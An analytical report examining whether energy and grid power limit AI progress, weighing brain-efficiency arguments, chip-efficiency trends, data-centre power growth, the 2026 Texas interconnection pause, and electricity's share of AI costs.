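The first commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asked why efficiency should matter so much when an AI could have a brain the size of a factory. Nearly all the energy people produce goes to things other than human brains, so a machine could use thousands of times as much power as a person and still be affordable. One commenter recalled a comparison with flight, in which birds may use fewer calories per mile, but a jet flies faster and carries passengers.

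Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, also thought Cannell gave energy too much weight, because the electricity for each agent would be cheap. According to one of the replies, Cannell accepted that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost. Someone who appears to be Cannell calls GPU production "by far the current bottleneck" in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a discussion of his claims.

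This seriously weakens any argument that limits on efficiency imply a limit on capability. A chess grandmaster's brain uses about as much power as a beginner's, so systems that use the same power can differ greatly in ability. And if more ability does take more power, a developer can supply it until power runs short or costs too much. Cannell's best answer is that building a much larger machine takes time, because chip factories can't increase their output by several powers of ten at once. That is true, but then the limit on speed comes from manufacturing rather than energy.

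### Estimates from simulating a brain

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much stronger conclusion than Cannell. They extrapolate from the Blue Brain Project, a very detailed simulation of brain tissue, to the power needed to simulate a whole human brain. They multiply that figure because a superintelligence would have to surpass a large population of cooperating people, not just one person. They conclude that such a system would probably use orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialised countries have available.

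*AHaH Computing* (2014) estimates the power needed to simulate a human-sized cortex in real time by scaling up an IBM simulation of a billion nerve cells and ten trillion synapses, about as many as in a cat's cortex. The IBM simulation ran on 147,456 processors, or 2.9 megawatts at 20 watts each. The human-sized version would need more than seven gigawatts, 350 million times the brain's 20 watts. A million such simulations would need about 2,000 times the world's present electricity supply (own arithmetic).

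These figures are for simulating brains, which AI does not have to do. Simulating a system usually takes far more computation than doing what the system does. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, but it would need billions to add them by simulating the electrical behaviour of every transistor in a pocket calculator. Most of the computation in a simulation of a nerve cell goes to modelling the cell's chemistry and electricity, whether or not those details matter for thought.

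In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain performs. One of his methods starts with the computation that artificial systems use to approximate the function of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. Another calculates the most computation that the brain's energy budget could support. He warns that none of his methods directly gives the minimum computation a machine would need to do the same tasks, since the most efficient method may differ from both the brain's and current AI's.

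Language models allow a more direct comparison. The 65-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier used 3.5 joules per token. Cannell equates the speed of human thought with about ten tokens per second. At that rate, the model would draw 35 watts. A model using 100 times as much energy per token would draw 3.5 kilowatts, about a two-millionth of the seven gigawatts (own arithmetic). These models don't match people at everything, but they write, translate and program without simulating nerve cells.

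Comparing the brain with a whole supercomputer is similarly misleading. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, which does not yet approximate human intelligence. The supercomputer's power use reflects what its owners chose to build, so it is weak evidence of how much power a well-designed AI would need.

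Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and suggest that imitating biology or other new technologies could solve the problem. As Sandberg wrote about a similar claim in 2016, few if any AI developers think they have to stay with current architectures. Even for those architectures, Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion depends on simulation being the right model for AI.

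### One kilowatt per agent, read both ways

Suppose an AI agent able to do one person's mental work draws one kilowatt all year. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, enough for 3.5 billion such agents if nobody used electricity for anything else. Each agent would use 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $440 to $880 at 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates above. All the arithmetic is this report's own.

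| Power per agent | Where the figure comes from | Agents on all the world's electricity | Electricity per agent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | Cannell's long-term estimate | 350 billion | $4 to $9 |
| 1 kilowatt | Cannell's estimate for GPUs | 3.5 billion | $440 to $880 |
| 20 kilowatts | The higher figure in the prize discussion | 175 million | $8,800 to $17,500 |
| 7 gigawatts | Scaled-up cortex simulation | 500 | $3 billion to $6 billion |

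Someone who sees energy as a limit would point out that the 3.5 billion agents the entire grid could power are fewer than one for every two people alive. Running ten agents per person would take more than 20 times today's electricity supply.

Someone who sees energy as a cost will focus on the last column. An agent that did a skilled worker's job for $880 of electricity a year would be worth running almost anywhere. A single gigawatt site could run a million such agents, which is more than enough to change how research or business works.

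Both readings use the same arithmetic correctly. The ceiling limits how many agents the world can run, while the price determines whether running another one is worthwhile. Operators would have to outbid other users for power long before their agents used the whole grid. Neither reading addresses how capable each agent could become. The electricity for a single agent would be prohibitively expensive only if the simulation figure were correct, and that estimate has the weakest basis.

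### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips can still improve

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let AI models run on short number formats, thinks gains in hardware efficiency are nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, forget that computation is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the data still have to travel. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip with a very high peak speed, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

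Cannell's essay gives a geometric reason. Halving the size of a chip's features quadruples the number of transistors that fit on it, but at best doubles the number of wires that can leave it. Stacking memory in many layers would shorten the distances data has to travel. But in an earlier comment, Dettmers said that a silicon structure as dense as the brain would overheat, and that even a few extra layers are barely economical to manufacture.

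Dettmers believes that GPUs stopped improving in performance per unit of cost around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they could add only once, such as circuits specialised for AI arithmetic, faster memory, and number formats of sixteen, then eight, then four bits. He expects that in 2026 or 2027 engineers will run out of ways to improve the connections between chips within a rack.

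This matters because, as Dettmers puts it, "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose each step of progress takes ten times as much computation. If efficiency doubles every two years, a developer using constant power can advance one step about every seven years, for training runs of equal length. Without efficiency gains, each step needs ten times the power. Starting from 100 megawatts, the third step would take 100 gigawatts and the fifth would take ten terawatts, nearly three times the world's electricity supply (own arithmetic). Better algorithms could change this, but Dettmers thinks the design behind today's language models is already close to physically optimal. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling could continue for one or two more years.

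He also draws on biology, saying that the calories available to primates predict the number of their nerve cells very accurately, and that a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger brain in her child as well as her own. The comparison does not apply well to computers, because a data centre's owner can increase its energy supply by adding a second power line.

Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu expects better software and four-bit training to recover much of the rest. He also points out that today's models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs can do.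 Fu and Dettmers later debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Dettmers again stressed the movement of data, while Fu focused on the performance that developers leave unused.

Fu's figures show room for improvement, but not how much energy it would save. A chip running at 20 per cent of its peak speed could become at most five times as fast, and its operations per joule would rise by less than that because busy circuits draw more power than idle ones. If a chip drew 500 watts at 20 per cent and 700 watts at 60 per cent, for example, tripling its speed would only roughly double its operations per joule. As Dettmers points out, much of the unused capacity is also idle because the chip is waiting for data. Fu has the better case for the next few years because developers can still get more out of existing chips, but they can make this kind of gain only once.

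### How fast efficiency has risen and how much remains

Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough check on Dettmers's claim. The table shows each chip's peak speed divided by its maximum power (own arithmetic), excluding speedups from skipping zeros. Efficiency in actual use is lower.

| Chip | Year | Trillion sixteen-bit operations per joule | Trillion operations per joule in the shortest floating-point format |
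|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 | 0.07 (16-bit) |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 | 0.42 (16-bit) |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | 0.78 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 (8-bit) |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 | 2024 | 2.1 | 8.3 (4-bit) |
| Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 | 2025 | 1.8 | 10.7 (4-bit) |

The numbers support much of his account. The sixfold jump in 2017 came with the V100's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 26-fold in the shortest available format but only about fourfold in sixteen-bit arithmetic, where it fell with the most recent chip. The rest of the gain came from shorter formats, and a four-bit number has few bits left to remove.

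But in the table, 16-bit operations per joule rose fivefold between the V100 and the first Blackwell chip, doubling about every three years. Dettmers could still be right that progress stopped around 2018, because he was writing about performance per unit of cost, which can stay flat while energy efficiency improves if better chips also cost more.

Estimates of the remaining gains vary widely. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) added up the least energy that standard chips could lose to switching transistors, wire resistance and leakage current through transistors. Their central estimate was that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those then in use. At one doubling every three years, that would take about 23 years. At the same rate, the threefold gain that Cannell cites would take about five years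 from 2021. Sixteen-bit efficiency had already risen 2.7-fold between the A100 and the first Blackwell chip (own arithmetic). But the threefold figure is about transistors, so it doesn't rule out further gains from better chip designs.

If an AI agent initially uses one kilowatt, a threefold gain in energy efficiency would let today's world electricity supply run about 10 billion agents, and a 200-fold gain would let it run about 700 billion. After the 200-fold gain, each agent would use five watts, a quarter of what the human brain uses (own arithmetic).

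## The view that power supply already sets the pace of AI

Chips perform more operations per joule every year, but AI developers have been buying so many that their total power use keeps rising. Chip makers release a new generation every year or two, whereas a large gas turbine can take five years to arrive. Many people who build data centres or plan grids therefore think power supply already determines how fast AI improves. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress".

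If power supply already sets the pace of AI, a shortage of power must be holding back computing, and the lack of computing must be holding back capability. There is good evidence that power has held back computing in some places, but much less evidence that it has delayed better AI.

### How fast the demand is growing

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the power requirement of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. It rose from 13 megawatts in January 2019, for Summit at a US national laboratory, to an estimated 300 megawatts in March 2025, for Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. If the trend continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips and need nine gigawatts, according to *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, a PYMNTS news report on the findings.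 The number of chips in these machines and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so computation grew about 2.6-fold. Power grew more slowly than computation because the number of operations per joule rose about 1.3-fold a year (own arithmetic).

The largest sites have since grown a little faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. By November, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic had overtaken Colossus 2, with 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third, with 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

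These figures cover only the computing hardware, while the 300 megawatts for Colossus included cooling. Adding a fifth for cooling, as Epoch AI does for Amazon's sites, brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 megawatts, four times what Colossus needed 20 months earlier. At that rate, power demand doubles about every ten months (own arithmetic), which matches the rate Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for the record since mid-2024.

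Electricity use by data centres as a whole is growing much more slowly. It rose 17 per cent, from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 485 in 2025, although use at AI-focused sites rose 50 per cent. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports the 2025 figures in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

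A year earlier, in *Energy demand from AI*, the IEA had projected 945. The forecast hardly changed, even though investment rose sharply. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centres, than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The IEA says bottlenecks have made faster growth before 2030 less likely. It expects electricity use at AI-focused sites to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 per cent a year, half the rate of 2025 (own arithmetic). But the bottlenecks it lists include chips and capital as well as electricity, so the forecast doesn't show how much of the slowdown is due to power.

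### How a site gets its power

A developer starts by finding land near a strong transmission line and asking the local utility for a connection. In Texas, a 2025 state law requires the developer of any site of 75 megawatts or more to show that it controls the land, make a financial commitment and disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Disclosure matters because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one, which makes the queue look longer than it is.

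Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site drawing full power, for example on a hot afternoon when a major line has just failed. If another line would overload, the site has to wait for an upgrade or accept less power. The result also depends on which neighbouring sites get built, so a single withdrawal can make a study out of date. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, therefore planned to study its large applicants as a group called Batch Zero. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to take part, which is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site.

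Next, someone has to build the connection, which usually includes new lines and a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to one the site can use. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, says that buyers now wait four or five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months. Its figures need some caution, because it also says that the world's data centres will use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026, double the IEA's figure for 2025 and more than the IEA expects even in 2030.

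A grid connection is little use unless power plants can supply it when demand is highest. Gas turbines now take up to five years to arrive, according to *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, a June 2026 analysis by the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. DIGITIMES puts the projects stuck in such queues at more than 2,500 gigawatts, but this total includes both plants that would supply power and sites that would consume it, so it does not measure a shortage. The developer also needs environmental permits, and the grid operator has to approve switching the site on.

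In 2024, Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

Both can be true because a quoted lead time applies to a customer who orders today, while the biggest developers may have reserved equipment long before they broke ground, or bought land that already had a connection. Some generate their own power. The steps also overlap. If a study takes one year, construction two and transformers four, doing them one after another takes seven years, but starting them all on the same day takes four. Adding up published lead times therefore exaggerates the delay for a well-prepared company, though it may be about right for a newcomer.

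Works in Progress, a magazine about economic and technological progress, agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck for American data centres. It argues that there is no energy shortage and that the difficulty is connecting so many new sites. DIGITIMES similarly reports that the industry's concern has shifted from whether enough electricity exists to whether it can arrive on time. Both claims are about how quickly data centres can get power, not how much they can eventually get.

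### Evidence that power has held projects back

The most direct evidence came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In an interview in late 2025, he said that his problem was the risk of having chips in stock that he could not plug in, rather than a shortage of chips. That would make power the limiting factor, but he also said that he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling already installed, so part of his problem was construction.

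Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* says that Microsoft has disclosed an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it cannot fill for lack of power. The paper also says that 26 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in 2025 was delayed and another 10 per cent was postponed with little notice. Of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026, it counts only about five as under construction. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure, so it benefits if people believe more is needed.

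NYU DRI starts from a smaller total of 12 gigawatts planned for 2026 and says that nearly half faces delay or cancellation, mainly for lack of power equipment. The two totals differ by a third, which suggests that people use the word "planned" loosely. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021, and announcing a campus costs far less than building one. A cancelled project is evidence of a power shortage only if it also had customers, money and chips.

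Auctions for future capacity give a more objective sign of scarcity. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, pays power plants in advance to promise to be available when demand peaks. In December 2025 it held an auction for the year starting in June 2027. The price hit the cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, compared with $29 for the year that started in June 2024. PJM still secured 6.6 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability target. A high price normally attracts new plants, but developers can't respond quickly if they have to wait five years for turbines. The auction shows that the region expects to be short of generation, but not that any AI site has gone without power.

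Some of the delay comes from doubts about demand. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes that utilities hesitate to pay for large upgrades because they fear AI's growth could suddenly stop. She also cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that big buyers hesitate to sign long contracts because cheap new energy could leave them stuck in an expensive deal. If neither side commits, a power line that everyone would eventually use may not get built.

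Power may limit American developers, but China's case shows that it isn't the limit everywhere. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, Ma said that people there took energy for granted, and Fortune (2025) reports that they regard it as a "solved problem". Yet PYMNTS gives China 15 per cent of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers, compared with 75 per cent for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has had limited access to the most advanced chips, so extra power would do little to increase its computing capacity.

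Chips may be scarce in America too. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Colossus 2 may run short of cooling next. Epoch AI projects that the site will have enough power equipment for 1.5 gigawatts of computing but enough permanent cooling for only about 1.39 gigawatts, so xAI may have to bring in mobile coolers. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* sensibly models finance, hardware and electricity together, because when one shortage ends, another often becomes the limit.

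### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid. Applicants for large connections had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The highest demand ERCOT had ever met was 91 gigawatts. Abbott said that growth on this scale could endanger the grid, and that some data centres had failed to answer a state survey on their water and power use.

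ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Sites outside ERCOT's region, and sites that generate all their own power without connecting to its grid, may have been exempt from the order, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits.

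The audit grew out of a smaller one that ERCOT had already planned. In August, Cobler (2026) reported that it would cover up to 300 projects, mostly data-centre proposals. By December it covered more than 400 data-centre projects. The survey had over 250 questions, on topics such as tax breaks, water and effects on neighbours.

Texas had resumed issuing environmental permits by 16 November. There was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, although some news stories had reported that the whole freeze was over. On 3 December, KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95 per cent of the projects had answered. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. Even then, developers could not count on a return to normal, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised a moratorium on data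 centres.

In September, while the pause was in force, ERCOT sorted part of the queue. It provisionally put 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 158 projects totalling 128 gigawatts in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts, about three-fifths of the capacity it sorted (own arithmetic), from the Batch Zero study. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* argues that this kind of screening could help serious developers by clearing out speculative requests, but criticises the state for not publishing a standard that projects could aim to meet.

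A queue of 474 gigawatts is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI needs. But the top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, so removing the speculative requests would still leave a very large amount to connect.

The pause supports a broader version of the view that power sets the pace, one that includes political limits on connections as well as energy shortages. Politicians stopped the connections over reliability, water and the interests of residents, not because Texas had run out of energy. A company can't overcome that kind of obstacle just by ordering turbines early. The IEA also reports growing local resistance to data centres elsewhere.

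How much computing the pause delayed depends on how close the affected sites were to opening. A finished building that waits four months to switch on loses four months of computing, while a site that still has two years to wait for transformers may lose nothing. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, one of the world's largest AI sites, is in ERCOT's region and more than doubled in size during the year of the pause. It had about 300 megawatts in operation in April 2026 and 824 in November, according to Epoch AI, though the figures don't show how much of this growth came after August.

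### What forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by then, and that power was likely to become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing. It thought single campuses could plausibly reach one to five gigawatts by 2030.

New Carlisle passed the bottom of that range about four years early. At 10¹² operations per joule, Sharma's figure for 2026, the whole site could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The 2030 forecast is 22 times larger. If computing capacity at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI finds it has since August 2024, the largest site could perform that many operations in 100 days by the middle of 2029 (own arithmetic). A real run might use only part of a site, but it could also last longer than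 100 days or use several sites at once.

So far, construction has kept up with a forecast that expected power to be the first limit. Epoch AI has itself become less worried, and argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, largely because developers can pay for ways round the grid.

Its forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030 comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which it wrote with EPRI, an electricity research institute. The method is a rearranged version of the growth identity:

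$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training computation}}{\text{growth in operations per joule} \times \text{growth in length of run}}$$

Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year. The best AI chips perform about 40 per cent more operations per joule each year, and Epoch AI expects training runs to become 10 to 20 per cent longer each year. Runs can't keep lengthening at the old rate of 26 to 50 per cent a year, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the power needed for training grows about 2.8-fold a year (own arithmetic: 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15)). The published range is 2.2 to 2.9.

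Epoch AI notes that it did not work out in detail whether anyone could supply this much power. The forecast therefore estimates how much power developers would want if computation kept growing as before, and it isn't evidence about whether they will get it.

Forecasts for AI as a whole differ even more. The table gives them all in gigawatts, and we converted yearly energy use to average power where necessary. In January 2025, RAND, a research organisation, published forecasts based on extrapolating growth in the supply of AI chips.

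| Forecast | What it covers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, average use in 2030 | 108 |
| DIGITIMES | All data centres, average use in 2030 | 114 to 154 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 | over 100 |
| RAND | AI capacity worldwide in 2027 | 68 |
| RAND | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 | 327 |
| Anthropic | AI capacity needed in the United States by 2028 | at least 50 |

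Capacity is higher than average use because sites rarely run at full power, but this cannot explain a threefold difference. Analysts also disagree about current capacity. EPRI and Epoch AI started from about five gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States in mid-2025, or ten worldwide if America has half. Epoch AI later put the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the end of that year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, reaching 100 by the end of 2030 would take growth of 27 per cent a year, and reaching RAND's 327 would take 61 per cent (own arithmetic).

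Meeting the higher forecasts would require a big change in the American grid. US electricity use rose by 2.1 per cent in 2025, and the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts an increase of more than 420 terawatt-hours over the next five years. Going from five to 50 gigawatts of AI capacity would add 394 terawatt-hours a year if the sites ran at full power (own arithmetic). That is nearly all the growth the IEA expects from homes, factories, vehicles and data centres combined. Anthropic, which wants faster permits and connections, says that 50 gigawatts is needed by 2028.

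Grid planners have been raising their forecasts too. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, expected in its 2025 assessment that summer peak demand would grow by about 224 gigawatts in ten years. That was over two-thirds more growth than it had forecast a year earlier. But planners build these forecasts partly from requests like the ones in Texas, so speculative requests can inflate them. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that the pause could affect ERCOT's own long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment.

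Planned sites show some signs of a slowdown ahead. The largest in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then, so these plans imply a doubling every 16 months instead (own arithmetic). This may somewhat overstate the slowdown, because Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has started, and a company that breaks ground early in 2027 might still finish a bigger one by the end of 2028.

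### When a late building means later capability

Most of this evidence, such as the long queues, scarce electrical transformers and missed opening dates, shows only that some data centres will open later than their owners hoped. To show that a lack of power also delayed AI's capabilities, one would need an example of a developer that had its chips and methods ready but started a training run late, or made it smaller, because no power was available anywhere. Nadella's remark comes closest, but it was about Microsoft's cloud capacity, not a delayed model.

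The computing capacity of the largest single site has kept growing quickly while people have complained about power. Epoch AI estimated that the leading sites in mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power every ten, so operations per joule rose by about 40 per cent a year (own arithmetic). Power has therefore not stopped the largest sites from growing, though they might have grown faster with more of it.

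Developers can also choose which uses of power to cut. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A company short of power can limit what its customers use, or postpone some experiments, and continue its most important training run. Customers would notice the shortage well before it affected the best models. Microsoft's backlog is a shortage of this kind. A long shortage would do more harm, because researchers find better algorithms through experiments, and sales to customers help pay for the next generation of data centres.

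A single delay has a fairly small effect. Suppose a developer plans to double its computing capacity every seven months, but a new site opens six months late. Just before the site opens, the developer has about 55 per cent of the computation it had planned. With the scaling exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses, a model trained with that much computation would have about 4 per cent more avoidable error than planned (own arithmetic). Once the site opens, capacity resumes its planned growth, six months behind schedule.

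Permanently slower growth in power would matter far more. In the earlier example with invented numbers, power doubled every year and effective compute grew sixfold. If grids and turbine makers could expand the power available to AI by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. After five years, developers would have less than a quarter of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, and the gap would keep widening for as long as the shortage lasted (own arithmetic).

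## The view that electricity is an affordable cost

A developer who can't get enough power from the grid can often get it another way by paying more. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that its price could double without changing most developers' plans. People who see energy as an affordable cost accept that grid connections are slow, but they say power is scarce only at ordinary prices.

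### Queues and prices

American utilities mostly sell electricity at rates that regulators approve, and they connect new customers roughly in the order they apply. A company willing to pay five times the usual rate to power a data centre can therefore be stuck behind a customer who would not pay that much, unless it gets power from somewhere else.

Levitt and Giuffre, analysts writing for S&P Global, expect data centres to need more electricity than the American grid can generate and carry. They expect customers to pay a premium for power that is available quickly, or at the hours and places where the grid is most stretched, and say the shortage doesn't mean the demand will go unmet.

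Even CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, is mainly about "speed-to-power", or how fast a data centre can get electricity. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much spending more money can shorten the wait.

### Electricity's share of the bill

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated how much developers had spent on electricity up to 2023. For each model's final training run, they compared the electricity bill with the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year (own conversion) as better ones appear. Electricity averaged 9 per cent of the combined cost. For four well-known models, including GPT-4, they also counted experiments and staff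 pay. Electricity then made up 2 to 6 per cent of the total, and staff 29 to 49 per cent.

Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost when hardware is counted by the value it loses during training rather than by its purchase price. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the training run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity, because the chips could be used for other work afterward. Cottier and colleagues also warned that power could still be a bottleneck despite its small share of the cost, because regulation and logistics could make it hard to secure.

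Newer estimates cover whole data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI puts the total at $8.5 billion a year, with the up-front spending spread over the life of the equipment and a return for investors included. It assumes an electricity price of $83.40 per megawatt-hour, computers that use 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, and 14 per cent extra for cooling and other losses. On those assumptions, the site uses about 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.59 billion, or 7 per cent of the annual total (own arithmetic).

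Power equipment adds somewhat more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarises research by the brokerage Bernstein, attributes about 6 per cent of the capital cost to generators and turbines and 5 per cent to transformers. Together, these shares would be about $4 billion of Epoch AI's $38 billion (own arithmetic).

Electricity's share of the cost may fall with the next generation of chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a higher capital cost for sites that use Nvidia's newest design. If all the extra spending went on computing equipment, electricity would make up about 5.5 per cent of the yearly cost (own arithmetic).

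### One gigawatt for one year

A site's yearly cost can be written as

$$C = K + pE$$

where $p$ is the price of electricity, $E$ is the amount the site uses and $K$ is everything else. Epoch AI's figures imply that $K$ is about $7.9 billion, of which $7.6 billion is the yearly cost of capital equipment and buildings. Roughly $24 billion of the initial investment goes on computers and networks, and $14 billion on buildings and other long-lived items (own estimate from the factors Epoch AI uses to spread the two kinds of cost).

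If the site draws a full gigawatt all year, $E$ is 8.76 terawatt-hours. This is somewhat more than Epoch AI's site uses, so the table slightly overstates the importance of electricity (own arithmetic).

| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $8.4 billion | 6% |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | $8.8 billion | 10% |
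| $200 | $1.75 billion | $9.7 billion | 18% |
| $500 | $4.38 billion | $12.3 billion | 36% |
| $900 | $7.88 billion | $15.8 billion | 50% |

Raising the electricity price from $100 to $200 increases the total cost by a tenth, so a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 9 per cent less computation. At the largest sites, where computing capacity doubles every seven months, growth makes up that difference in about a month. With the scaling exponent of 0.063 used earlier, a model trained with 9 per cent less computation would have only 0.6 per cent more avoidable error (own arithmetic).

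The lifespan of the chips affects the site's yearly cost much more than the price of electricity does. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity would have to become more than eight times as expensive to add as much to the yearly cost as the three-year lifespan does (own arithmetic).

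### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the site is finished and full of chips but has to wait a year for power. The owner still bears about $7.6 billion in capital costs and gets no computing in return. That is nine times the extra cost of a year's electricity if the price doubled from $100 per megawatt-hour, and fourteen times if it doubled from $60. Even if the site would only have broken even, the owner should be willing to pay up to about $870 per megawatt-hour extra for that year rather than leave it idle (own arithmetic).

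Most developers would try not to buy the chips so early. Waiting would let them avoid most of this loss and buy better chips. They would instead lose a year's profit from the site, and perhaps customers to a rival.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90 per cent. They conclude that a developer could recover the cost of a power plant with 20 days of revenue.

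That rate can't be typical. If a third of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025 served customers at this rate, it would bring in $1 trillion a year (own arithmetic), far more than AI developers earn. Some sites may approach it while customers pay high prices for a scarce model, but a developer can't count on that for the life of a power plant. Even without such high revenue, the capital costs alone are large enough to justify paying more to avoid delay.

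### Power plants on site

A data centre can generate its own electricity on its side of the utility's meter, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. Some of these sites have no grid connection. Others use their own power plant until they are connected to the grid and then keep it as a backup.

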